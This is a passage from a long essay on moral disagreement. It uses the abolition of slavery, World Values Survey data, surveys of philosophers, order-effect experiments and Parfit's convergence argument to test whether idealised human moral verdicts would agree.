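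John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discussed Brandt's case in 2008, but they put more weight on research that used the methods of social psychology. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett had studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than among those in the North. They attributed the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding peoples, for whom a reputation for violence helped protect cattle from thieves. Doris and Plakias argued that Northerners and Southerners would probably still disagree under ideal conditions, because their disagreement doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts or any other obvious distortion.

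They presented this as tentative, and critics have questioned it. David Brink counts failing to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs as a distortion in itself, and Cohen and Nisbett did not test whether the code of honour would survive such reflection. It might not, because the herding that gave it a purpose has mostly disappeared. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser also doubted that the evidence about honour could settle the question. They proposed the rural Maya, who did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, as a better example of fundamental disagreement.

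Risberg and Tersman (2019), in *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, make the test easier for sceptics to pass. Many philosophers think people should suspend judgment when they find that someone equally well placed disagrees with them. If so, disagreement can't survive ideal conditions, because anyone who kept their opinion would be reasoning badly. Risberg and Tersman therefore ask whether people free from distortion would reach agreement, and they count two people who suspend judgment as not having reached it.

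The shared-computation thesis must meet this stricter standard because it predicts that idealised verdicts will coincide. Suppose a Hopi parent and a white American knew everything about birds and had heard every argument about them. If both ended up unsure whether the children's game was wrong, they would no longer disagree, but the thesis would still fail in this case.

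## The rejection of slavery

The dispute over slavery ended, at least in law and in public speech, after about two centuries, whereas the Hopi and white Americans never had to settle whether children may torment birds. The slavery dispute was largely about whom moral rules protect, because slaveholding societies usually had strict rules against seizing and selling a free neighbour.

Before 1700 most large societies accepted slavery, and some of their most respected texts defended it. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. The Book of Exodus prescribes punishment for an owner who beats a slave to death, but lets him off if the slave recovers within a day or two, because he owns the slave. But Aristotle also mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves, but he gave up the ban within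 a few years. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, preached around 380 that nobody could own a being made in God's image. Neither man started a lasting movement.

The lasting movement against slavery grew out of Quaker protests in the American colonies and took shape in London in 1787, when a committee formed to abolish the slave trade. Britain banned the trade in 1807. An Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people in most British colonies, though it bound most of them to their former owners until 1838. Haiti's slaves had already freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. The United States ended legal slavery through the Emancipation Proclamation, issued in 1863 during the Civil War, and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888.

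International law against slavery came later. The Slavery Convention of 1926 committed its parties to abolish slavery "progressively and as soon as possible", and Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits slavery and the slave trade in all their forms. No country voted against the Declaration, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, where slavery was legal until 1962. Oman abolished it in 1970 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981.

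### What the agreement covers now

No state now recognises a legal right to own a person, and hardly anyone defends such a right in public. But a state can stop enforcing owners' claims without making it a crime to enslave someone. The legal scholars Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain reported in 2020 that 94 states, almost half the members of the United Nations, had no criminal law against it. Mauritania made slavery a crime only in 2007.

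Practice lags further behind. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Most of their exploiters hide or deny what they do, which suggests they expect others to condemn it. This is evidence of a shared public norm, though not of what the exploiters privately believe.

Nearly everyone accepts that no person may own another, but people still dispute when a state may compel someone to work. The 1926 Convention let governments impose forced labour for public purposes, and colonial powers used it to build roads and railways. The Thirteenth Amendment still permits involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. In 2024 a majority of California's voters rejected a proposal to end forced labour in the state's prisons.

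### Smith's argument from history

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith observes that people once disagreed about slavery as deeply as they now disagree about other questions, and that moral argument helped end the disagreement. He says the same has happened with workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. He concludes that present disputes would probably also be resolved if everyone were fully rational. When a dispute seems hopeless, we can often explain why in ways that make it less of a threat to this conclusion, for instance because one side is ignorant of the facts or reasons badly.

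Smith's proposed explanation, quoted in Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), is that "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows" and that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason alone can reach. Smith takes this to require that all fully rational creatures would end up with the same desires. The shared-computation thesis concerns only most humans, so it could be true even if Smith's claim about all fully rational creatures is false.

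Whatever caused the agreement, Smith's induction has a selection problem. Slavery, votes for women and democracy are on his list because those disputes moved towards a settlement. A list drawn up in 1800 might also have included whether eating meat is wrong, whether suicide is permissible and how much the rich owe the poor. To estimate how often argument ends a moral dispute, we would need a list made without knowing the results, and Smith doesn't have one.

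### Agreement without good reasons

Hassan grants that moral agreement has increased and asks why. He calls causes of agreement "arational" if they don't work by giving people good reasons. Some of them operate even while people argue, since a skilled speaker can win with a bad argument. People also conform because they are afraid to stand out, as in Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiment, where people who had each seen a spot of light move differently in a dark room gave increasingly similar reports once they had to describe it in a group. The people on the losing side may also be unable to respond. When a colonial power controls the schools and courts, its subjects have few means of maintaining a rival morality.

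Agreement can also arise without argument. People around the world have come to wear the same brands of shoe, presumably without reasoning their way to it. A group may care more about having one rule than about which rule it is. Rulers can also give people practical reasons to agree. Hassan's examples are the tax that Islamic states levied on non-Muslims and the wealth and alliances that drew Scandinavian nobles to Christianity. The descendants of people who converted for such reasons grew up believing sincerely.

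A defender of Smith can answer that these causes explain single cases but not the pattern, since there is no obvious reason why fear in one country and taxes in another would push people the same way. Hassan replies that one arational process might produce the pattern, and he gives two candidates. The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that norms survive better when they fit human emotions, so rules against upsetting acts tend to outlast other rules. Nietzsche thought that the weak in hierarchical societies resent the strong and adopt values that protect themselves, such as equality.

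Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Smith's argument, but the argument's strength depends on how well each explanation fits the details. If worldwide abolition had a one-in-a-thousand chance under one explanation and an even chance under another, the first would be possible but much weaker.

Hassan, too, is arguing against moral realism, and some of the arational causes he cites are much less damaging to the shared-computation thesis than to realism. If norms against cruelty spread because they fit emotions that nearly all humans have, their spread is evidence that humans share an important part of whatever procedure produces their moral verdicts. Norms that spread through taxes, conquest or fear of standing out don't provide this evidence, because those causes could spread almost any norm among people who had nothing in common.

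### What ended slavery

Abolition had causes of both sorts. British abolitionists argued from natural rights and scripture, but they relied at least as much on testimony. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, published his life story in 1789. A diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people packed side by side, hung in homes and taverns across the country. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with almost 400,000 signatures. More than 10,000 people had signed an earlier petition in Manchester, even though the town had a commercial interest in the trade because its manufacturers sold cloth to slave traders.

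Religious groups first organised the movement against slavery. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that slavery broke the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. Quaker meetings referred the protest to higher meetings, but none acted on it. Philadelphia's Quakers did not bar slaveholders from membership until 1776, after decades of preaching and visits to owners' homes. The threat of expulsion was the kind of social pressure Hassan describes, though most of the people who applied it had come to their view by argument. Christians also used the same scriptures to defend slavery, and Baptists in the American South formed their own convention in 1845 because Northern Baptists would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries.

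Slaves themselves did much to end slavery. The revolution in Haiti led the French government to abolish slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in other colonies in 1802. In December 1831 up to 60,000 slaves in Jamaica joined a revolt. The authorities put it down and executed more than 300 people, and Parliament passed the abolition Act less than two years later. The revolt made slavery harder to maintain. It also strengthened the moral case against slavery, because slaves who risked hanging to be free were plainly not content.

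Economic interest is harder to assess. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for some sixty years, which makes it unlikely that the country as a whole acted simply for profit. But the owners' economic interests did shape the terms of emancipation, under which Parliament paid them £20 million and paid the slaves nothing.

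Abolition then spread abroad by force. Between 1808 and 1860 the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships. In 1850 it entered Brazilian harbours to attack slave ships, and Brazil suppressed the trade that year. The sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 under threat of a blockade. In the American South the Union army freed most slaves against the will of their owners, and many white Southerners still thought slavery had been just.

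The agreement of the world's governments on slavery adds little to the evidence from Britain and a few other places, because most other governments changed their laws under pressure from states that had already changed theirs.

### Telling argument from pressure

If argument led people to reject slavery, we would expect them to have done so before they faced penalties, and some to have done so against their own interests. This describes Britain's petitioners well, but not the sultan of Zanzibar. We would expect rulers who abolished slavery under threat to bring it back once the threat ended, unless their subjects had come to reject it by then.

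The clearest recent revival of slavery was by the Islamic State, which enslaved Yazidi women and children in Iraq in 2014 and published a religious defence of doing so. By then, more than 120 Muslim scholars had signed an open letter telling the group's leader that Islam forbids the reintroduction of slavery. They were under no military pressure to object, but one of their reasons was that the whole world, including Muslims, had agreed to abolish slavery. Even a sincere rejection of slavery can therefore rest partly on a consensus that force helped to create.

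Changes of opinion provide another test. The philosopher David Brink claimed in 1989 that in almost all cases where informed reflection changed people's attitudes to practices like slavery, the change was from approval to disapproval. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, is a famous example. But the American South is a serious exception. Many of its leaders in the 1780s called slavery an evil that they could not yet afford to end. By 1837, when cotton had made slavery far more profitable, Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good", and educated Southerners wrote long books defending it. Brink could reply that money had corrupted their reflection. That is probably true, but he would need a way to recognise corrupted reflection without relying on its conclusion.

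A third test is whether abolition arose more than once. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British movement, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves often fought it, but no enduring campaign succeeded before the British one in the eighteenth century. He argues that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared.

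Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 large slave societies each had the same chance of producing a lasting movement. If that chance was 30%, the probability of seeing no more than one movement would be

0.7^20 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7^19 ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. If the chance was only 10%, the probability would be about 39%. Brown's observation is therefore good evidence that such movements seldom arise. It understates how often they might have arisen, since Britain's campaign soon reached the remaining slave societies and left them no time to produce their own.

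The rarity of abolitionism is strong evidence against the idea that people easily work out that slavery is wrong. It is weaker evidence against the shared-computation thesis, which concerns what people would think after idealisation. Slaveholders had strong reasons not to listen to their slaves, and nearly everyone else had grown up with slavery. But the more the thesis relies on such obstacles to explain why people accepted slavery, the less the eventual agreement supports it.

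### Anderson on moral learning

Most people believe that rejecting slavery was an improvement, usually because they think slavery is wrong, but a defender of slavery would not accept that reason. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asks how we can know that the change was a case of learning without assuming that our present view is correct. She answers as a pragmatist, testing moral principles by what happens when people live by them.

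In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) summarises her proposal to judge a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms through a process that generally corrects mistakes, we have reason to think the new norms are better. She describes two such processes, reducing bias and carrying out "experiments in living", and illustrates both with examples from the history of abolition.

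Bias explains why good arguments against slavery failed for so long. According to Anderson (2015), appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome the prejudices that racism and inequality had entrenched in the United States. The Germantown protest, for example, appealed to the Golden Rule, which slaveholding Quakers already accepted. But a slaveholder who thought Africans needed a master could apply the rule and conclude that, in their place, he would want one too. He needed evidence about Africans themselves, and books and speeches by former slaves such as Frederick Douglass were hard to reconcile with his belief that they needed a master.

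The experiments in living began with emancipation. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would starve, turn to crime or refuse to work. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where governments tried various systems of free labour and the freed people contested the terms. Many in Jamaica left the sugar estates to farm their own plots. Sugar production fell, and planters declared the experiment a failure, but the freed people could point out that they were feeding their families and had never aimed to grow sugar for someone else. In Anderson's account, disputes like this one taught people what freedom involves beyond the absence of an owner.

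An experiment needs a standard of success, and planters and freed people in Jamaica had different ones. Anderson argues that everyone affected should help to design and interpret the experiment, because this makes systematic bias easier to correct. A defender of hierarchy could object that giving each person a say already assumes the equality at issue. But even without assuming equality, it is sensible in any inquiry to distrust people who judge their own case and to consult those who know most about the facts, and slaves knew more about slavery than anyone. This doesn't settle how much weight the slaves' interests deserve, but it is enough to discredit the claim that they were content.

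Reducing bias closely resembles idealisation, since both give people facts, arguments and some knowledge of their own motives. Anderson's cases are therefore some of the best historical evidence for the shared-computation thesis. In Britain and the northern United States, large numbers of people with little to gain learned more about slavery and turned against it. But these were Protestant societies that shared a language and a political vocabulary of liberty. Their agreement is weak evidence of what people elsewhere, such as in the Ottoman Empire, would have concluded from the same testimony.

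*The dynamics of moral progress* instead argues that moral progress comes mainly from changes in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are able to know. It also describes new beliefs and new institutions as deeply intertwined. The emphasis on changing conditions fits the long delay between the first good arguments against slavery and the first mass movement against it. It would also mean that a society's circumstances help determine which arguments its members seriously consider.

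### Liberal values as evidence of moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016), a robust moral realist, extends the argument from slavery to other moral changes. By liberalism he means treating persons as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. He writes that over the past few centuries societies have become more liberal about war, torture, execution, racial segregation, empire, democracy and votes for women. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

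Huemer thinks rival explanations require too many coincidences. Genes can't have changed fast enough to explain, for example, the decline of American racism in the 1960s. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but it would then be a coincidence that women gained the vote and torture lost support in the same era. Huemer thinks people have some capacity to recognise moral truths by reason, though bias and custom usually override it. In each generation, a few people recognise slightly more than their neighbours and persuade them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but excluded atheists. Once his readers had accepted that much, later reformers could argue for more.

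On Huemer's account, the injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable, given that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that people tend to abolish what they think unjust. The injustice itself did not cause anyone to act. The premise about accuracy is the weak point, because the historical trend toward liberal values supports it only if those values are accurate, which the trend was supposed to help establish. Huemer also expects reformers to be more rational and more influential than their opponents, but ten of the first twelve American presidents owned slaves at some time.

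In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Nathan Cofnas (2019) argues that the alternative explanations do not need coincidences. He explains the trend by self-interest and empathy, and argues that neither tracks moral truth. Most people have always disliked being bullied. Judging by the groups anthropologists studied in the twentieth century, nomadic foragers do not let one man give orders to another. Farming then supported large populations and armies, and hierarchical states absorbed or destroyed their neighbours. Since then, majorities have demanded better treatment whenever they had the power to get it, so part of the modern trend is a return to earlier, less hierarchical norms.

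When one group succeeds in claiming freedom, it encourages others to do the same. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why, if the colonists had perceived a moral truth about equality, they had not already applied it to her. He concludes that they were mostly concerned with their own interests, and he sees no reason to think her motives were different. The court's decision is harder to explain by self-interest, since the judges and jurors were not enslaved themselves. Cofnas suggests that a strong abolitionist movement had made them receptive.

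The explanation for such people, and for the British petitioners, has to be empathy. Cofnas notes that owners sometimes formed bonds with their slaves, that images of the Atlantic crossing were especially effective, and that Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to awaken sympathy. He adds that peace makes people more sensitive to violence. For example, crowds once watched burnings, but people later found hangings too cruel to hold in public. He argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors' kin and partners, and so gives no access to moral facts.

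Explaining the rejection of slavery by empathy and self-interest poses a serious challenge to robust realism. Nearly all of this explanation is compatible with the shared-computation thesis, because empathy is an obvious candidate for part of the shared procedure. Self-interest fits the thesis less well. If each oppressed group demands freedom only for itself, the result may be a truce between people whose moral procedures have little in common.

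In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Marcus Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument for robust realism but draws a different conclusion. He defends Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, which reduces moral truths to truths about what it is rational for people to do given their own ends. If oppression provokes revolt, it serves neither the oppressed nor their oppressors in the long run, so his theory predicts convergence on liberal values. He cites David Gauthier's argument that rational people who compete for scarce goods would accept only fair terms of cooperation, since they can't expect others to agree freely to anything else.

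Slavery is an awkward case for this theory. Arvan admits that some slaveholders and tyrants may benefit from illiberal systems all their lives, and that this raises questions about whether moral norms apply to everyone. A Jamaican planter who died rich in 1780 had little self-interested reason to free anyone. Arvan could reply that slavery would eventually harm planters as a class, but most people think that this planter, too, was doing wrong. An advantage of Arvan's theory is that historians can test it. Evidence that revolts and the fear of revolts drove abolition would support it. The British campaign counts against it, because the British public mostly had nothing to fear from slaves.

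Jeroen Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) attributes convergence to socialisation, similar technologies and economies, lessons from history, the need to cooperate across borders, and consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they treat like cases differently and correct one of the verdicts. Hopster's explanation doesn't rely on moral facts, but consistency reasoning is still reasoning. Smith's view and the shared-computation thesis would fit better with a history in which such reasoning caused much of the convergence than with one in which trade and imitation caused nearly all of it.

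### Are national values converging?

Huemer, Cofnas and Arvan all assume that societies are converging. The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981, provides data to test this. Forty of its questions appeared in all seven waves up to 2022, and 406,185 people in 76 countries answered them. On 27 of the 40, the countries' average answers grew further apart over time.

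The spread between countries widened most on homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australian respondents who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey to 18% in the latest, while the share in Pakistan rose from 32% to 49%. Rich Western countries account for most of the divergence, but neighbouring countries have become more alike. Wealth is associated with distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa.

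Moral views in two societies can shift in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Countries diverged on slavery before they converged. If each country is scored 1 if it has abolished slavery and 0 if it has not, and p is the share that has, the variance between countries is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when a tenth of countries have abolished slavery, rises to 0.25 when half have, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. A survey that covered only the first half of this process would have correctly shown that countries were becoming more divided over slavery.

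Huemer could therefore say that the world is halfway through a similar change on sexuality and divorce. This is consistent with how the divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move detectably further apart in the 2010s. But the data don't guarantee that the change will be completed. On the questions that divided countries most, average answers in Asia and Africa have hardly moved in forty years, and on obedience Pakistan moved away from Australia.

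The results weaken Huemer's claim that the liberal trend affects virtually every country, at least for recent decades and for these subjects. None of the 40 questions mentioned slavery, so the results are not direct evidence about it. The results also fit the earlier finding that countries differ more over sexual questions than over offences against cooperation.

Democracy, another of Huemer's examples, has declined since he wrote that it seemed poised to take over the globe. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. A coup can end a democracy without changing its citizens' values, so these counts are weaker evidence about moral belief than a survey would be. Opinion can also split within a country, as it did on political issues in the United States between 1988 and 2024, according to the American National Election Studies. The results of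 the World Values Survey's eighth wave, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, will give a first indication of whether the gap between countries has begun to close.

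## Philosophers and citizens who reflect on the same question

The shared-computation thesis predicts that people's moral verdicts will move closer together as they learn the facts and weigh the arguments. Few people answer the World Values Survey right after hearing opposing arguments at length. Professional philosophers weigh such arguments throughout their careers, and some ordinary citizens have done so for a few hours or days in experiments that recorded their opinions before and after.

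### What professional philosophers think

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey of philosophers who mostly work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. They invited 7,685 people in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed the questionnaire. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Most of the rest gave another answer, such as that the question was unclear.

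| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 20% |
| Switch (kill one to save five) | Flip the switch, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Footbridge (push one to save five) | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
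| Economic system | Socialism, 53% | Capitalism, 30% |
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

Normative ethics is the search for general principles of right and wrong. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could endorse several theories, and 18% gave some other answer, so the three percentages in the last row add up to 100 only by coincidence.

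Philosophers therefore agree much more about abortion and execution than about the theories that are supposed to settle such questions. This somewhat supports the shared-computation thesis, which requires people's verdicts to match but not their descriptions of how they reach them. However, philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible (a correlation of −0.65), and 67% of respondents were atheists. Philosophers may agree about abortion more because of who becomes a philosopher than because of what they find out by reflecting.

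Eating meat is a better test, because neither side can easily claim that the other hasn't heard the arguments. Specialists in normative ethics, who know those arguments best, were about as divided as their colleagues, with 49% favouring vegetarianism or veganism compared with 45% of all respondents.

Some of the respondents had also answered a survey in 2009, so Bourget and Chalmers could compare the same people's answers eleven years apart. The share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, and the share who chose only deontology fell from 23% to 21%, while virtue ethics rose from 16% to 19%. A simple measure of agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared shares. Among those who named exactly one of the three theories, this probability went from about 35% to 34%, close to the minimum of 33% that an even three-way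 split would give.

For most answers, the net change among these people was under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to confirm that philosophers seldom change their minds. But the net change can be small even when many philosophers change their minds, because those who abandon a theory offset those who adopt it. One of the larger shifts was on Switch, where the share who would flip the switch fell from 75% to 67% after eleven more years of reflection, so these philosophers agreed less than before.

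About 80% of the survey's respondents identified with the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities, and the survey included no questions from non-Western traditions. Because most respondents had similar training, their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared moral computation, and their disagreement despite that training is stronger evidence against one.

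Of the philosophers surveyed, 70% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% said they cannot. A defender of the shared-computation thesis can accept that this is true of people as they are now, but has to explain why idealisation would remove even rational disagreements.

### Order and wording

The defender might answer that philosophers disagree because many of them judge particular cases badly. But it is common to assume that philosophers judge cases well. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers offer an "expertise defense" against evidence that irrelevant details sway laypeople. They say we can't assume that such details also sway trained philosophers.

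Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases, in varying order, to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some pairs were trolley problems. Others compared harming someone with failing to help, or a drunk driver who kills somebody with one who is lucky enough to get home safely. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

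Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and one other case, either Footbridge or a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

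Participants gave flipping the switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. When Switch came first, 24% gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating, but when Footbridge came first, 45% did. The order affected philosophers' ratings as much as other participants', and it also affected the ratings of those who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave their two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second.

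Telling half the participants to reflect led more of them to distinguish between the two cases. This half took about twice as long, and 39% of them rated the cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

The second part of the experiment varied only the wording. An unusual disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the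 difference reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts who know this problem should know that the numbers are exact, but the effect was no smaller among them.

These results raise a problem for the idea that each person has a definite idealised verdict. If someone's view of Switch depends on which case came first, extrapolating their view might give different verdicts depending on the order in which arguments are presented. Yudkowsky's account could include a standard for which orders are fair, or count only verdicts that are the same in every order. The second option is safer, but it would leave some moral questions without an answer even for a single person.

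This is less serious if such effects are uncommon, and they may be. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, order again had a strong effect on the trolley questions. Of the philosophers who refused to push the man, 33% also refused to flip the switch if they had seen Footbridge first, compared with about 16% otherwise. But order had no reliable effect on nine other pairs of related questions chosen for testing. Some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own results also did not replicate. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in another. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%. Philosophers' principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five well-known biases and found that some affected the experts too, but that in some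 cases the experts did slightly better than laypeople.

A minute and a half is also very little time to reflect. The experiments show that thinking a little harder does not remove these effects, but not what would happen if people saw both orders and both wordings and had a week to reconcile their answers.

### Parfit's mountain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the main traditions in ethics disagree much less than they appear to. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argues that the best versions of three theories support the same principles, and compares their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. The first theory comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. The second is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably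 reject. The third is rule consequentialism, on which we should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit first revises Kant's test to ask what everyone, not just the person acting, could rationally choose, because a thief might be able to will that everybody steal. His argument is then roughly as follows.

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for universal acceptance.
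2. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles, because they would make things go best.
4. Nobody's other reasons, such as self-interest, are strong enough to make choosing them irrational.
5. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

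The first premise is Kantian and the conclusion is rule consequentialism. Parfit adds that if these are the only principles everyone could rationally choose, then nobody could reasonably reject them, so they also pass the test of Scanlon's contractualism.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Suppose you are stranded on one rock and five strangers on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock before the tide rises. The principle that would make things go best requires the rescuer to save the five. Parfit claims only that you could rationally choose this principle, not that you must prefer it. Giving up your life for five others would not be irrational, he argues, though it would also be rational to want to live. This is plausible, but less so if the person alone on the rock is your child. If a parent could not rationally choose a principle that lets the child die, then no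 principle for such cases passes the test, and the argument fails for those cases.

Parfit also has to change the theories before they agree. Scanlon allowed people to reject a principle only on their own behalf, so that many small complaints could not together outweigh one person's terrible burden. Parfit argues that Scanlon should give up this restriction, but for many contractualists it was the reason to prefer contractualism to consequentialism. In a commentary published with the book, Susan Wolf made a similar point about Kantians, who may have good reason to protect people's autonomy even if things go somewhat worse as a result. She did not think it would be a disaster if ethics contained several values that no single principle unites.

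The argument also leaves out many philosophers. It does not cover virtue ethics, the most popular answer in Bourget and Chalmers' survey, or act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results and may therefore push the man off the bridge. Even people who accepted the whole argument could still disagree about which principles would make things go best. A vegetarian and a meat eater might agree that we should follow the best principles about animals but still disagree about whether those principles allow eating meat.

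Whether the three theories converged mattered to Parfit because he was a robust moral realist. Risberg and Tersman quote his worry that if other people would still disagree with us deeply in ideal conditions, we could not claim a special ability to recognise moral truths: "How could we be so special?" Whether or not the three theories are true, it would support the shared-computation thesis if philosophers who started from different principles and reflected separately came to the same ones. Parfit's argument is weaker evidence than that, because he revised all three theories himself and wanted them to converge.

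### Telling convergence from conformity

People who discuss a question often change their minds, but this does not mean their views have moved closer together. When their views do move closer, they may only be trying to fit in. Suppose five people rate a policy from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent) before and after a discussion. The table gives two invented outcomes, with the variance measuring how far apart the ratings are.

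| Occasion | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| First outcome, afterwards | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Second outcome, aloud in the group | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Second outcome, in private six months later | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |

In both outcomes the mean rises by one point. In the first, everyone becomes more favourable, but they disagree exactly as much as before. Deliberation has changed their minds, but the result is not evidence of convergence. In the second, the variance falls by 95% during the meeting and then returns to its original level, so the agreement was probably conformity.

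Several precautions help researchers to distinguish convergence from conformity.

- Private answers. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line roughly a third of the time after everyone else in the room had given it aloud. They did so much less often when they could write their answers down in private.
- Independent groups. If reasons are pulling people together, separate groups should move towards the same answer. If members are only following whoever speaks first or most confidently, each group may settle somewhere different.
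- Later follow-up. Agreement that depends on company should fade once people go home. In the 1990s the criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues found that students who had become less supportive of the death penalty during a university course had largely returned to their earlier opinions two or three years later.

The need for independent groups follows from how variance adds up. For groups of equal size,

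total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' means

Suppose two groups of five people each start with the ratings 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The variance is 8 within each group and 8 across all ten people. After a discussion, everyone in one group says 2 and everyone in the other says 8. The variance within each group is now 0, but the variance between the group means is 9, so the total variance has risen from 8 to 9. An experimenter who studied only one of the groups would have seen its members reach complete agreement.

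Even with these precautions, independent groups that read the same briefing booklet may be biased in the same direction by what it omits. People may also drop a good opinion within a year because they have forgotten the reasons for it. Researchers can address the first problem by giving groups different booklets, and the second by reminding people of the arguments before the follow-up.

### A weekend in Texas

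In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. One of the best-known American examples, America in One Room, took place near Dallas over four days in September 2019. Its 523 registered voters received briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in small groups with trained moderators and questioned experts and politicians. Another 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

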